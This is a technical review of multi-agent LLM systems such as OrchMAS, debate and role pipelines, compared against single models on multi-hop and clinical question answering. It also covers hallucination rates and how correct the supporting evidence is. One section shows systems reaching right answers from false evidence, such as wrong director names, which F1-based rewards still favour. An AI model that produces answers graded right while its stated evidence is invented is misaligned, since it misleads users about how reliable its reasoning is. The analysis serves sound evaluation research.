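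The results for the version without an environment support the same conclusion. It tied with the version without roles on TriviaQA and did slightly better on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and PopQA. It should have done much worse if it had no large model and the other version had lost only its role names. *Prompt-R1* never had roles and still reached 44.53 on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, so removing role names from requests seems unlikely to explain why a similar system with a larger executor would fall to 25.00.

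The ablation may therefore have removed much of the larger model's help along with the roles. One possible explanation is that the run-time prompt has the coordinator send each request as a structured call with separate fields for the prompt and the role, and the executor's instructions begin with that role. The format reward also checks each turn for these parts. If Feng and colleagues deleted the role without adapting the rest, some calls may have failed, or the coordinator may have learned during training to answer without making calls. This is speculation, and the 2WikiMultiHopQA result is some evidence against it. The version without roles got 48 questions right there, compared with 34 for the trained Qwen3-4B and 42 for the version without an environment, so it may still have had some help from the larger model.

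The paper doesn't report how often each reduced version called the executor or what the executor replied, so it's unclear whether the large model was still contributing.

The reduced versions of OrchMAS may also have had another problem. On BookSum, which tests summaries of book chapters, all three scored below 12 for similarity to the reference summaries, while the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 42.32. Losing one component shouldn't make the system so much worse than its own small model before training. Faulty output, such as empty or badly formatted answers, would explain scores this low better than the loss of a role.

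The test without repeated turns is easier to interpret, at least on PopQA and TriviaQA. The single-turn version got one more question right than the full system on each, so one exchange was enough there. It got 22 fewer right on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16 fewer on MuSiQue. This fits the idea that chained questions need several requests, but it doesn't show that those requests need different roles. A single turn can't include a researcher followed by a clarifier, so the test removes the extra requests and the separate roles at the same time.

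A cleaner ablation would keep the trained coordinator, the executor and all five turns, but give the executor the same neutral role every time. This would still only test role names in general, because the coordinator invents many roles besides the researcher, clarifier and assistant. To test the three-role split itself, Feng and colleagues would also need to compare it with other ways of dividing the same number of calls.

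### Accuracy without a hallucination rate

Feng and colleagues argue that separate roles reduce hallucination, but they report no hallucination rate. Exact match (EM) scores can't measure hallucination, because an invented birthplace and an answer of "unknown" both score zero.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports correct and incorrect answers separately for GPT-OSS-120B, the executor in OrchMAS, without internet access. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the model answered 29.8% correctly and 49.1% incorrectly, and the remaining 21.1% were neither. OpenAI calls the share of incorrect answers the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, which has about four thousand short factual questions, the model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. These results show that the model OrchMAS relies on for facts often states false ones when it works from memory,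 though the rates don't carry over to multi-hop datasets with different questions.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate because two systems with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how often they mislead a user. In the same results, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 35.6% of PersonQA questions correctly, only 5.8 points more than GPT-OSS-120B. Its hallucination rate was 36.1%, 13 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B's, because it also left more questions without a definite answer.

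On MuSiQue, 75 of OrchMAS's 96 answers were not exact matches, but this isn't a count of hallucinations either, because the 75 may include correct answers with different wording, as in the Greenaway example, and they leave out correct answers that the system reached through a false intermediate fact.

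## Comparison with a single model and with debate at equal budgets

The OrchMAS paper does not compare its system with debate or with its own large model working alone. Other researchers have tested such alternatives, mostly with fixed prompts and no trained coordinator. These comparisons are difficult mainly because several agents usually write more text than one, and a model often answers better when it writes out more of its reasoning. A pipeline can therefore score higher just because it writes more, so a fair comparison gives every system the same limit on generated text.

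### How debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, describe a simple form of debate that later studies often test:

1. Several copies of one model answer the question independently.
2. A program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. The agents repeat this for a set number of rounds, by which time they usually agree.

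In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counts 595 gems and the other gets 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixes the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 only after another exchange.

In debate, every agent attempts the whole question instead of taking one part of it, and errors show up when the answers differ. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which every agent was wrong at first but the group still reached the right answer.

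They used three ChatGPT agents and two rounds. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects:

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One answer, then self-review | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not reported |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

The majority vote is the most useful comparison because it also draws on several answers. Debate clearly beat it on arithmetic, but the four-point lead on school mathematics is about the size of the margins of error. Debate also had a larger budget, since three agents debating for two rounds write at least six answers, while a vote among three agents needs only three.

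Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, were among the first to challenge these results. They tested debate and competing methods with GPT-3.5 on seven multiple-choice datasets, trying many settings for each method. No method led on every dataset. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the best score for the form of debate used by Du and colleagues was 64%, compared with 60% each for self-consistency and a single agent. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the single agent reached 33% and debate 27%.

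Those figures use the best settings for each dataset, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. When Smit and colleagues chose the settings on other datasets, this form of debate beat a single agent on medical questions but did worse than it on the rest. They concluded that debate may just be harder to tune than other methods, not worse. One system, in which a "devil" agent must contradict the first answer even when it is right, improved markedly when they told the agents to agree more often.

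Later work supports that last finding. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of debate methods, the collaborative form beat single-agent baselines on most datasets, while an adversarial form did worse, sometimes falling below the baselines. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*: agents competing to win write misleading messages, and agents seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too early. But researchers have compared few designs directly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that the field settled on one narrow design by convention.

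*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests more cleanly whether the exchange itself helps, comparing a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Compared with the vote, debate had no advantage on mathematics or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on common-sense questions. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents reread one another's answers in every round. None of these tests used multi-hop questions.

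### Seven systems with the same thinking allowance

Tran and Kiela did use multi-hop questions. They gave every system the same thinking-token budget, which is a cap on the text it may generate as intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The caps were 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and from the four-hop part of MuSiQue, and the models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran in seven systems:

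| System | How it uses the budget |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One call gets all of it |
| Single agent, longer thinking | The same, with a request to look for ambiguities first |
| Sequential | A planner lists steps, one agent carries out each step and passes on its output, and an aggregator gives the answer |
| Subtask-parallel | A planner lists independent subtasks, agents do them at the same time, and an aggregator combines the results |
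| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic work at the same time, and an aggregator combines their outputs |
| Debate | Two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and an aggregator picks one |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one |

The parallel-roles system comes closest to the researcher, clarifier and assistant. The fact extractor lists entities and intermediate facts, the skeptic points out pitfalls and other interpretations, and the aggregator returns only the answer. But the skeptic works from the question alone, so it can't check the extractor's facts. The two solvers also answer the question, which the trio's rules forbid before the last step. Each of the four roles gets only a quarter of the budget.

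The sequential system resembles the trio in other ways. Its planner is not allowed to answer, each agent must do only its own step, and the aggregator is not allowed to solve the question itself. But it has no agent whose job is to find errors. Neither system is therefore a direct test of the trio, and neither has a coordinator trained to ask good questions.

The agents also share less information than in the debate Du and colleagues designed. They exchange only final answers, so a critic can't locate the errors in its opponent's reasoning.

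The models apparently answered from memory. A diagram in the paper shows the single agent and the sequential system starting from the question and its "full context", but the printed prompts have a slot for the question and none for passages. The agents could therefore share only what the same model had learned in training, much as the researcher and clarifier do in OrchMAS. The results are weak evidence about a pipeline in which one agent searches documents.

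### Results from 100 to 10,000 tokens

These are the average accuracies over the four models and two datasets:

| Budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
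| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average. Its lead over parallel roles was 3.7 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 at 10,000, the largest budget. At 10,000 tokens, parallel roles scored higher in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The single agent's average was still higher mainly because of DeepSeek on MuSiQue, where the single agent scored 0.417 and parallel roles scored 0.354.

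Systems with the same token cap can use very different numbers of tokens. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 as a single agent, 4,465 in debate and 5,785 in parallel roles. A single agent stops when it has an answer, while every extra agent starts reasoning from scratch. With a cap of 2,000, the single agent used 1,345 tokens and scored 0.271, and parallel roles used 1,986 and scored 0.226. For this model, comparing systems at equal caps therefore makes the roles look better than they would if each system used the same number of tokens.

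The exception is the 100-token budget, where the single agent trails debate by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in any system. Gemini 2.5 Pro also exceeded the cap in multi-agent runs. Its debates used more than 300 tokens by Google's count, compared with 84 for the single agent. Google treats the requested budget as a guide and sets a minimum for some models, so several calls can overshoot a small cap. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate's lead at 100 tokens falls to about 4 points.

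The same model provides the best evidence for debate. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate than as a standard single agent at every budget:

| Budget | Single agent | Single agent, longer thinking | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.391 | 0.423 | 0.435 |
| 1,000 | 0.413 | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| 2,000 | 0.412 | 0.449 | 0.448 |
| 5,000 | 0.419 | 0.455 | 0.470 |
| 10,000 | 0.428 | 0.436 | 0.458 |

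Extra thinking may explain debate's lead at the larger budgets. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate used 4,644 and the single agent 1,526. At 500 and 1,000, however, Google's reported count was lower for debate than for the single agent, although debate produced more visible reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that the reported count and the amount of visible reasoning often disagree, and they call the reported count unreliable, so it isn't possible to tell which system thought more.

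The reported 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to rely on for close comparisons. Qwen3-30B's score of 0.260 on MuSiQue has an interval of 0.260 to 0.271, but with 1,175 questions in that test, the choice of questions alone would give an interval of roughly 0.235 to 0.285. A few reported scores lie outside their own intervals. Each model also graded its own answers, but this matters less here because all systems run on the same model had the same grader.

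*PACE* (2026), a re-analysis of several such studies, interprets the results similarly. It reports that the single agent leads debate by 2.3 to 3.5 points at budgets of 1,000 tokens or more. In the averages above, the lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6, so the re-analysis may have weighted or selected the results differently.

The sequential system has so far not outperformed a single agent with stronger models either. With no cap on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model in the study, scored 0.491 on MuSiQue as a single agent and 0.489 in the sequential system. Tran and Kiela didn't repeat that test with debate or parallel roles.

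### Asking one agent to look for ambiguity

The longer-thinking version tests whether a single call can do the clarifier's job. Its prompt instructs the model to identify ambiguities, write at least two plausible interpretations, choose the most likely one and answer based on it. Tran and Kiela added this version because the Gemini models often stopped thinking long before reaching the cap.

The prompt helped the Gemini models on MuSiQue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over budgets of 500 tokens or more rose from 0.413 to 0.435, closing more than half of the gap to debate's 0.451. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 0.337 to 0.362, above debate's 0.343. The prompt did not help the two open-weight models at these budgets. With 1,000 tokens, it lowered Qwen3-30B's score on MuSiQue from 0.260 to 0.231.

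Tran and Kiela attribute the gain to longer thinking, but the FRAMES results suggest another cause. On FRAMES, the prompt also made Gemini 2.5 Flash write more visible reasoning, yet it didn't raise either Gemini model's score at any budget from 500 tokens up. Ambiguity is common in MuSiQue, according to the MARCH benchmark paper, whereas humans wrote the FRAMES questions. The prompt may therefore have helped on MuSiQue because it asked about ambiguity. If so, a developer should try the clarifier's instructions in a single prompt before adding a separate agent.

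### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela expected the single agent to do well because of a result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer and C everything the single agent has in front of it, including its own reasoning so far. Let M be a message that an agent writes from C, such as an evidence packet. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. There are two ways to expand the information that C and M provide together:

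I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C)

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The term I(Y; M | C) is what M adds for a reader who already has C. It is zero, because M depends only on C and perhaps on random choices that have nothing to do with the answer. The two right-hand sides are equal, so

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) ≥ I(Y; M)

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. A message can contain at most as much information about the answer as the context does.

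Suppose the context shows that Peter Greenaway was born in Newport in Wales, but the evidence packet contains only "Newport". If the assistant considers three towns of that name equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while a reader of the full context has none. A better packet would have included the country, but even a perfect packet would leave the assistant no better informed than that reader.

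The lowest error rate possible with C is also no higher than the lowest possible with M, because an agent with C could write the message M itself and then apply whatever rule an assistant uses to turn M into an answer.

This result applies to ideal readers, but real models use their context imperfectly. In the PRISM experiments, for example, GPT-4o answered better from filtered passages than from the full set, although filtering added no information. Tran and Kiela account for this by writing C̃ for the degraded version of the context that a model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as M, but it doesn't establish whether C̃ or M is more informative.

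The argument also assumes that M comes from C alone. An agent that searches for new documents or runs on a model with different knowledge can add facts to M that are not in C. The inequality is therefore evidence against splitting one model's memory among several agents, but it does not apply to a researcher with its own search tool.

### Damaging the context on purpose

If imperfect use of context is what gives a pipeline its chance, then damage to the context should favour the pipeline. Tran and Kiela tested this on MuSiQue with Qwen3-30B and a 1,000-token budget. They let the model think, damaged the resulting text and had the model answer from what remained. They did this for the single agent and for the sequential system:

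| Damage | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| 70% of words deleted | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| 70% of words masked | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 0.243 | 0.217 |
| 50% of tokens replaced at random | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 30 distractor sentences added | 0.256 | 0.233 |

The sequential system scores higher than the single agent under heavy masking and heavy replacement, as the theory allows. Its 2.5-point lead under heavy replacement is about 29 questions, which could be due to chance (z of about 1.5, ignoring that both systems answered the same questions). The order changes mostly because the single agent's score falls to 0.200, the same score it gets with a budget of only 100 tokens, while the sequential system's score hardly changes.

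All these tests damaged the model's own reasoning, not the documents. They show that a pipeline can withstand garbled reasoning better than one long chain does. They don't show that it handles a prompt full of irrelevant passages better, and the mildest result here, from the distractor sentences, doesn't support that claim.

### Questions that only one system answered

Both systems answered the same questions, which allows a paired test. These are the counts for four-hop MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens:

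| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 265 | 209 |
| Only the single agent right | 124 | 96 |
| Only the sequential system right | 72 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 714 | 810 |

If the two systems were equally good, the questions that only one of them got right would split about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from that:

z = (124 − 72) / √(124 + 72) = 52 / 14 ≈ 3.7

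For Qwen3-30B, z is about 2.9. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Keeping the individual answers allows a paired test, which gives a higher z than the 2.3 from an unpaired test on the same Gemini scores.

The pipeline still correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent missed. Always choosing the better of the two Gemini answers would have given 39% accuracy, compared with 33% for the single agent alone. On those 72 questions, the reference answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning 42% of the time and in the single agent's 12.5% of the time. The pipeline's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the right one. On the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the same breadth seems to have made the pipeline's reasoning drift off the question.

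In 23 of those 124 cases, nearly a fifth, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final reply. The same happened in 9 of the 72 cases the single agent lost. Feng and colleagues expect the assistant's step to be trivial once the evidence is complete, but the pipeline lost these 23 correct answers in the handover to the assistant. Keeping all 23 would have raised its accuracy by about 2 points, less than half of the gap.

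On the 714 questions that both systems got wrong, the reference answer appeared in the reasoning only about 3% of the time. This measure misses some of what the model knows, since the answer is also absent from the written reasoning behind many correct replies. Even so, it suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed because it never recalled the needed fact, and dividing the question among more copies of the model can't supply that fact.

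### A judge that reads the evidence

In two other systems for multi-hop questions, the agents have documents to draw on. Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, let two agents search and reason independently for up to seven steps. A judge then reads both records, including the retrieved text, and picks the better-supported answer. If neither is adequate, it writes its own. Wu and Cardie tested the system and several variants with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from each dataset. The scores are exact match (EM):

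| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Debate without search | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| One searching agent | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Three searching agents and a vote | 38.6 | 30.6 |
| Searching agents, judge sees only the answers | 37.4 | 31.0 |
| Searching agents, then debate, then judge | 39.8 | 32.8 |
| Reasoning Court | 42.2 | 36.0 |

On MuSiQue, access to documents mattered far more than how the agents were arranged. Among the systems with search, the judge did best when it could read how each agent had reached its answer. Adding a debate before the verdict lowered both scores by about 3 points. Wu and Cardie explain that the debaters had no new evidence, so their arguments only added noise. With 500 questions, a difference of that size could be chance on either dataset, although the systems ranked in the same order on a third dataset, on fact checking.

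These systems did not have equal token budgets. Reasoning Court makes 8.8 calls per HotpotQA question. The closest competing method combines one searching agent with self-consistency. It makes 9.8 calls and scores 40.6, so the judge's advantage over a method with a similar number of calls is small.

On HotpotQA, the judge chose correctly in 48 of the 53 cases where exactly one agent was right. It found the right answer in 10 of the 143 cases where the agents gave different wrong answers or no answers, and in none of the 115 where both gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between independent attempts made the errors visible. A clarifier that reads a single researcher's work has no such disagreement to use, but a developer could create it by running the researcher twice with separate searches.

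### Debating the method instead of the answer

*BELLE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses debate to plan how to answer a question before any agent tries to answer it. A classifier first assigns the question to a type, such as comparison or inference. Two opposing debaters then propose combinations of methods, including chain-of-thought prompting, a single search, repeated searches and splitting the question. A "fast" debater assesses the current round, a "slow" one keeps track of the whole discussion, and a judge turns the result into a plan. The same model then carries out the plan.

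With GPT-3.5-turbo, BELLE had an F1 of 66.5 on HotpotQA and 75.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 62.9 and 71.6 for BeamAggR, the strongest baseline. On MuSiQue, BELLE's lead grew with the number of hops, from 4.6 points for two hops to 5.3 for three and 7.6 for four. BELLE scored 29.2 on the four-hop questions.

Debate accounts for only part of this gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the two opposing debaters with one model that didn't debate, F1 fell to 63.7 on HotpotQA and 73.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Removing the fast and slow debaters, which monitor the debate, lowered F1 more, to 62.8 and 72.3. Without them, the debate about methods was no better than BeamAggR on HotpotQA, so most of the gain depended on the monitoring. The full system uses an average of about 20,700 prompt tokens per question, less than half of what the other agent systems in the comparison need, but Zhang and colleagues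 don't test a single planner with the same token budget.

### One model playing every role

A developer can also keep the roles without running separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a single conversation in which a program adds each role's instructions when its turn comes. If the separate agents would have used the same model, received the same history and followed the same rules for choosing the next step, the single conversation produces the same distribution of outputs, because the model receives the same text at every turn.

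The OrchMAS executor already works this way, since it receives the whole conversation in every role. The equivalence does not hold when each agent receives only selected fields, as in the OrchMAS templates.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and workflows designed by two automatic search methods, AFlow and OneFlow. On HotpotQA, running AFlow's workflow in one conversation instead of with separate agents cut the cost from $1.44 to $0.53 but also lowered F1 from 72.1 to 68.4. OneFlow's workflow scored 73.5 and cost $0.28 either way, which suggests that it had only one agent and there was nothing to merge. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 71.2. The HotpotQA results therefore support the paper's general conclusion, that one conversation can replace several agents, less strongly than its coding and mathematics results do. The savings are also estimates that assume ideal reuse of earlier computation.

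### When more agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks such as financial analysis, software repair and web research. Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but results ranged from a loss of 70% to a gain of 81%. Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. They did worst on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one.

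In multi-hop questions, agents can work on the two halves of a comparison at the same time but have to take the hops of a chain in order. The study's closest task to multi-hop question answering is BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding and combining information from several web pages. The single agent succeeded on 31.8% of these tasks, and a team that exchanged messages as in debate succeeded on 34.7%. A team whose members worked without contact did about a third worse than the single agent.

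Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is rough, because their statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in configurations it wasn't fitted to. The rule also fits the multi-hop results poorly. On four-hop MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens, all four models scored below 45% as single agents, yet the single agent beat both debate and parallel roles with three of them.

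*PACE* attributes the disagreement to the tasks and to what each study held equal. Kim and colleagues matched the number of steps a system could take while using tools, and reported that the debating teams needed about 3.6 times as many tokens as the single agent. Tran and Kiela matched the limit on thinking and gave the agents no tools. A team with search tools may gain from running more searches and from dividing the work, and neither study separates these two effects for a researcher, a clarifier and an assistant.

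## Whether the evidence becomes truer, or only the answer

The comparisons with debate and with a single model all score final answers, but a system can reach a right answer from false evidence. Feng and colleagues present three OrchMAS runs as successes, and in two of them the evidence names the wrong person.

### Two right answers with the wrong names

In one run, OrchMAS had to determine whether *Beauty and Bullets* has a director from the same country as the man who directed *In the Name of the King 3*. The executor, playing the researcher, replied that Derrick Ku of China directed the first film and Uwe Boll of Germany the second. The coordinator skipped the clarifier and answered "No", which matches the reference. But *Beauty and Bullets* is a 1928 silent Western directed by Ray Taylor, an American. The commentary on this run doesn't mention the error, and it gives Ku's country as Taiwan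 instead of China.

Feng and colleagues explain that the coordinator could skip the check because the evidence already contained two distinct countries. That made the comparison easy but did not show whether the evidence named the right director. They present this run in the same appendix as one that avoids premature commitment. If the other film had also had an American director, the right answer would have been "yes", and the same false evidence would have produced "no".

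The clarifier did take a turn in the run about the song "You're My One And Only Love". The executor had first replied that the performer was American, which conflicted with the coordinator's guess of Celine Dion, so the coordinator asked a clarifier to verify the artist's nationality. The executor then named Jimmy Brown, a jazz singer born in Chicago, and the coordinator called this "confirmed". Ricky Nelson first performed the song, and his single reached number 14 on the Billboard pop chart in 1957. Even if a Jimmy Brown once recorded it, nothing in the run shows that the question is about him.

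Nelson was American too, so the answer is still right, but the evidence got worse during the check. It had contained one true statement, and after the clarifier's turn it also contained a name that is probably false. The request was only for a nationality, which the executor had already given and had in its history, so any American singer would have fitted.

Because exact match (EM) ignores the evidence, it ranks the three printed runs in the reverse of the order one would want:

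| Question | Name in the evidence | Correct name | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of a film's director | Peter Greenaway | Peter Greenaway | 0 | 0.8 |
| Directors from the same country | Derrick Ku | Ray Taylor | 1 | 1 |
| Nationality of a song's performer | Jimmy Brown | Ricky Nelson | 1 | 1 |

The Greenaway run scored lowest because its answer included a county. Training rewards the coordinator by F1, so it would also favour the runs with the wrong names.

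A program could use the triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA for a better check, looking for the right name in each hop, such as Ray Taylor as the director of *Beauty and Bullets*. Both runs would fail this check at the first hop. It can't be fully automatic, because the researcher may write a name differently or state a true fact that the triples leave out.

Three printed runs can't show how common such cases are. *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers Using Evidence Information* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which GPT-4 gave the right answer with wrong supporting facts, using three datasets in two languages. On JEMHopQA, a Japanese set of multi-hop questions, the rate was 31%. Yadav and colleagues found that correct answers mostly had correct reasoning behind them, but their models had the passages to read. The problem may therefore be much more common when a model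 answers from memory, as the executor in OrchMAS does.

False statements in the evidence don't always spoil the answer, even when the answer depends on the disputed fact. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) describes a system that collects source text along one line of search and then answers in a single final call. The paper reports that this call can still answer correctly when earlier reasoning errors have led the system to collect wrong evidence, as long as it has collected the relevant evidence too. On 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the system's F1 was 1.1 to 15.9 points higher than that of Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises its own attempts and tries again. The system made 4.85 model calls per question, compared with Reflexion's 12.41. These results support separating the search from the answer, but F1 doesn't measure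 whether the collected evidence became truer. The final call also had source text it could use to correct an error, whereas the last turn in the film run had only the name Derrick Ku.

### Judging each claim in the explanation

Jang and colleagues measured the answer and the truth of the explanation in the same outputs. They compared a single agent with three multi-agent systems:

- Panel: three specialists answer, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
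- Debate: three agents exchange answers over two rounds, and an aggregator writes the final one.
- Hierarchy: three agents propose answers, three more read all the proposals and write improved ones, and an aggregator combines these.

Every agent in a system ran on the same model. The four models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with their reasoning modes turned off. Each system worked on 200 items from each of three clinical tasks:

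| Task | What the system has to do | What its claims are checked against |
|---|---|---|
| MedExpQA | Answer a multiple-choice medical exam question | A human-written explanation and medical reference texts |
| EHRNoteQA | Answer a question about a patient's discharge notes | The same notes |
| Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI | Find the unsupported statements in a discharge summary and say why | The doctor's account of the hospital stay |

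A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into single-fact claims and judged each one. On MedExpQA, if the human explanation didn't settle a claim, the judge checked 20 passages retrieved from a collection of 346,691. It labelled a claim a contradiction if a reference refuted it and a fabrication if no reference supported or refuted it. Some true but obscure claims will therefore count as fabrications, so Jang and colleagues call the fabrication rate an upper bound. On the other two tasks, the judge looked for claims that contradicted the source and for pairs of claims that couldn't both be true. The hallucination rate is the share of flagged claims in each explanation, averaged over all explanations.

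The multi-agent systems had a better task score than the single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons, one for each combination of multi-agent system, model and task. If the arrangement made no difference, one would expect 18, and 23 or more would occur about 7% of the time. Some gains were also small. The best result on MedExpQA, 89.5% for a multi-agent system on DeepSeek, was four questions ahead of the same model alone. The gain was clearer on finding unsupported statements, where the best result was GPT-5.4-mini's 0.497 with a multi-agent system, up from 0.415 with a single agent.

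The hallucination rate changed measurably in only 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, across the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two such changes at the 95% level, so most of the 12 are probably real. Chance would also be unlikely to make all of each model's changes go in the same direction.

These are the MedExpQA rates, in per cent of claims, for the models at the two extremes. Jang and colleagues also ran each system with seven agents instead of three:

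| System | GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Debate | 14.3 | 14.8 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Hierarchy | 13.6 | 15.1 | 32.5 | 33.7 |

As single agents, GPT-5.4-mini scored 15.3 and Llama scored 29.7. No arrangement changed either model's score by more than about five points, compared with a gap of about 14 points between the models. Going from three agents to seven changed very little. Across these six pairs and six more on EHRNoteQA, only one change was clearly different from zero.

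An average can also hide a rise in one kind of error when another kind falls. With DeepSeek on MedExpQA, the panel lowered contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims but raised fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel's explanations therefore contained fewer claims that a reader could look up and refute, and more that the reader couldn't check at all. The moderator's rule that two specialists must agree doesn't prevent this, because copies of one model can easily produce the same false claim.

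Across the four models, better task scores went with less hallucination, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.97. Within a single model, the correlation between task score and hallucination over its four systems ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. A developer who adds agents and sees accuracy rise therefore can't conclude that the explanations have become more truthful.

### Why the model matters more than the arrangement

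In another experiment, Jang and colleagues saved the proposals from the hierarchy and changed only the model that combined them. These are the contradiction rates on MedExpQA, in per cent of claims:

| Model that wrote the proposals | GPT-5.4-mini combines them | Llama-3.2-3B combines them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 14.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2. Putting it in either position brought the system close to that level, and only the all-Llama system did badly. The swap did not always help: with Qwen3-32B's proposals on Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI, the rate was 10.2 with GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator and 9.6 with Qwen itself, a difference within the margin of error.

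This result may not carry over to a researcher and an assistant, because the aggregator in the experiment also received the original case and the answer options. A strong model could therefore ignore poor proposals and work out the answer itself. An assistant allowed to use only the evidence packet can't do this. Given the packet from the film run, even a very strong assistant that followed its instructions would rely on Derrick Ku. The model that gathers the evidence is therefore likely to matter more in a role-separated pipeline than it did in the experiment.

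A third experiment tested how well each model repairs its own errors. Each model received the original item again, along with a list of the false claims from its first explanation and, for each contradiction, the reference passage that refuted it. Earlier research on self-correction had found that models repair errors better than they find them, so the list relieved the models of the harder task, finding the errors.

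| Model | Change in contradictions after feedback | Change in fabrications after feedback | Average change when working in a team, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10% (within noise) | +8% (within noise) | +1.7 points |

The models rank in the same order in every column. Explanations improved in a team only for the model that made the best use of feedback, and they worsened most for the model that made no measurable use of it. Llama removed most of the self-contradictions it was shown but also wrote new ones. On items it redid for other reasons, it added 0.16 contradictory pairs per item, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.4-mini.

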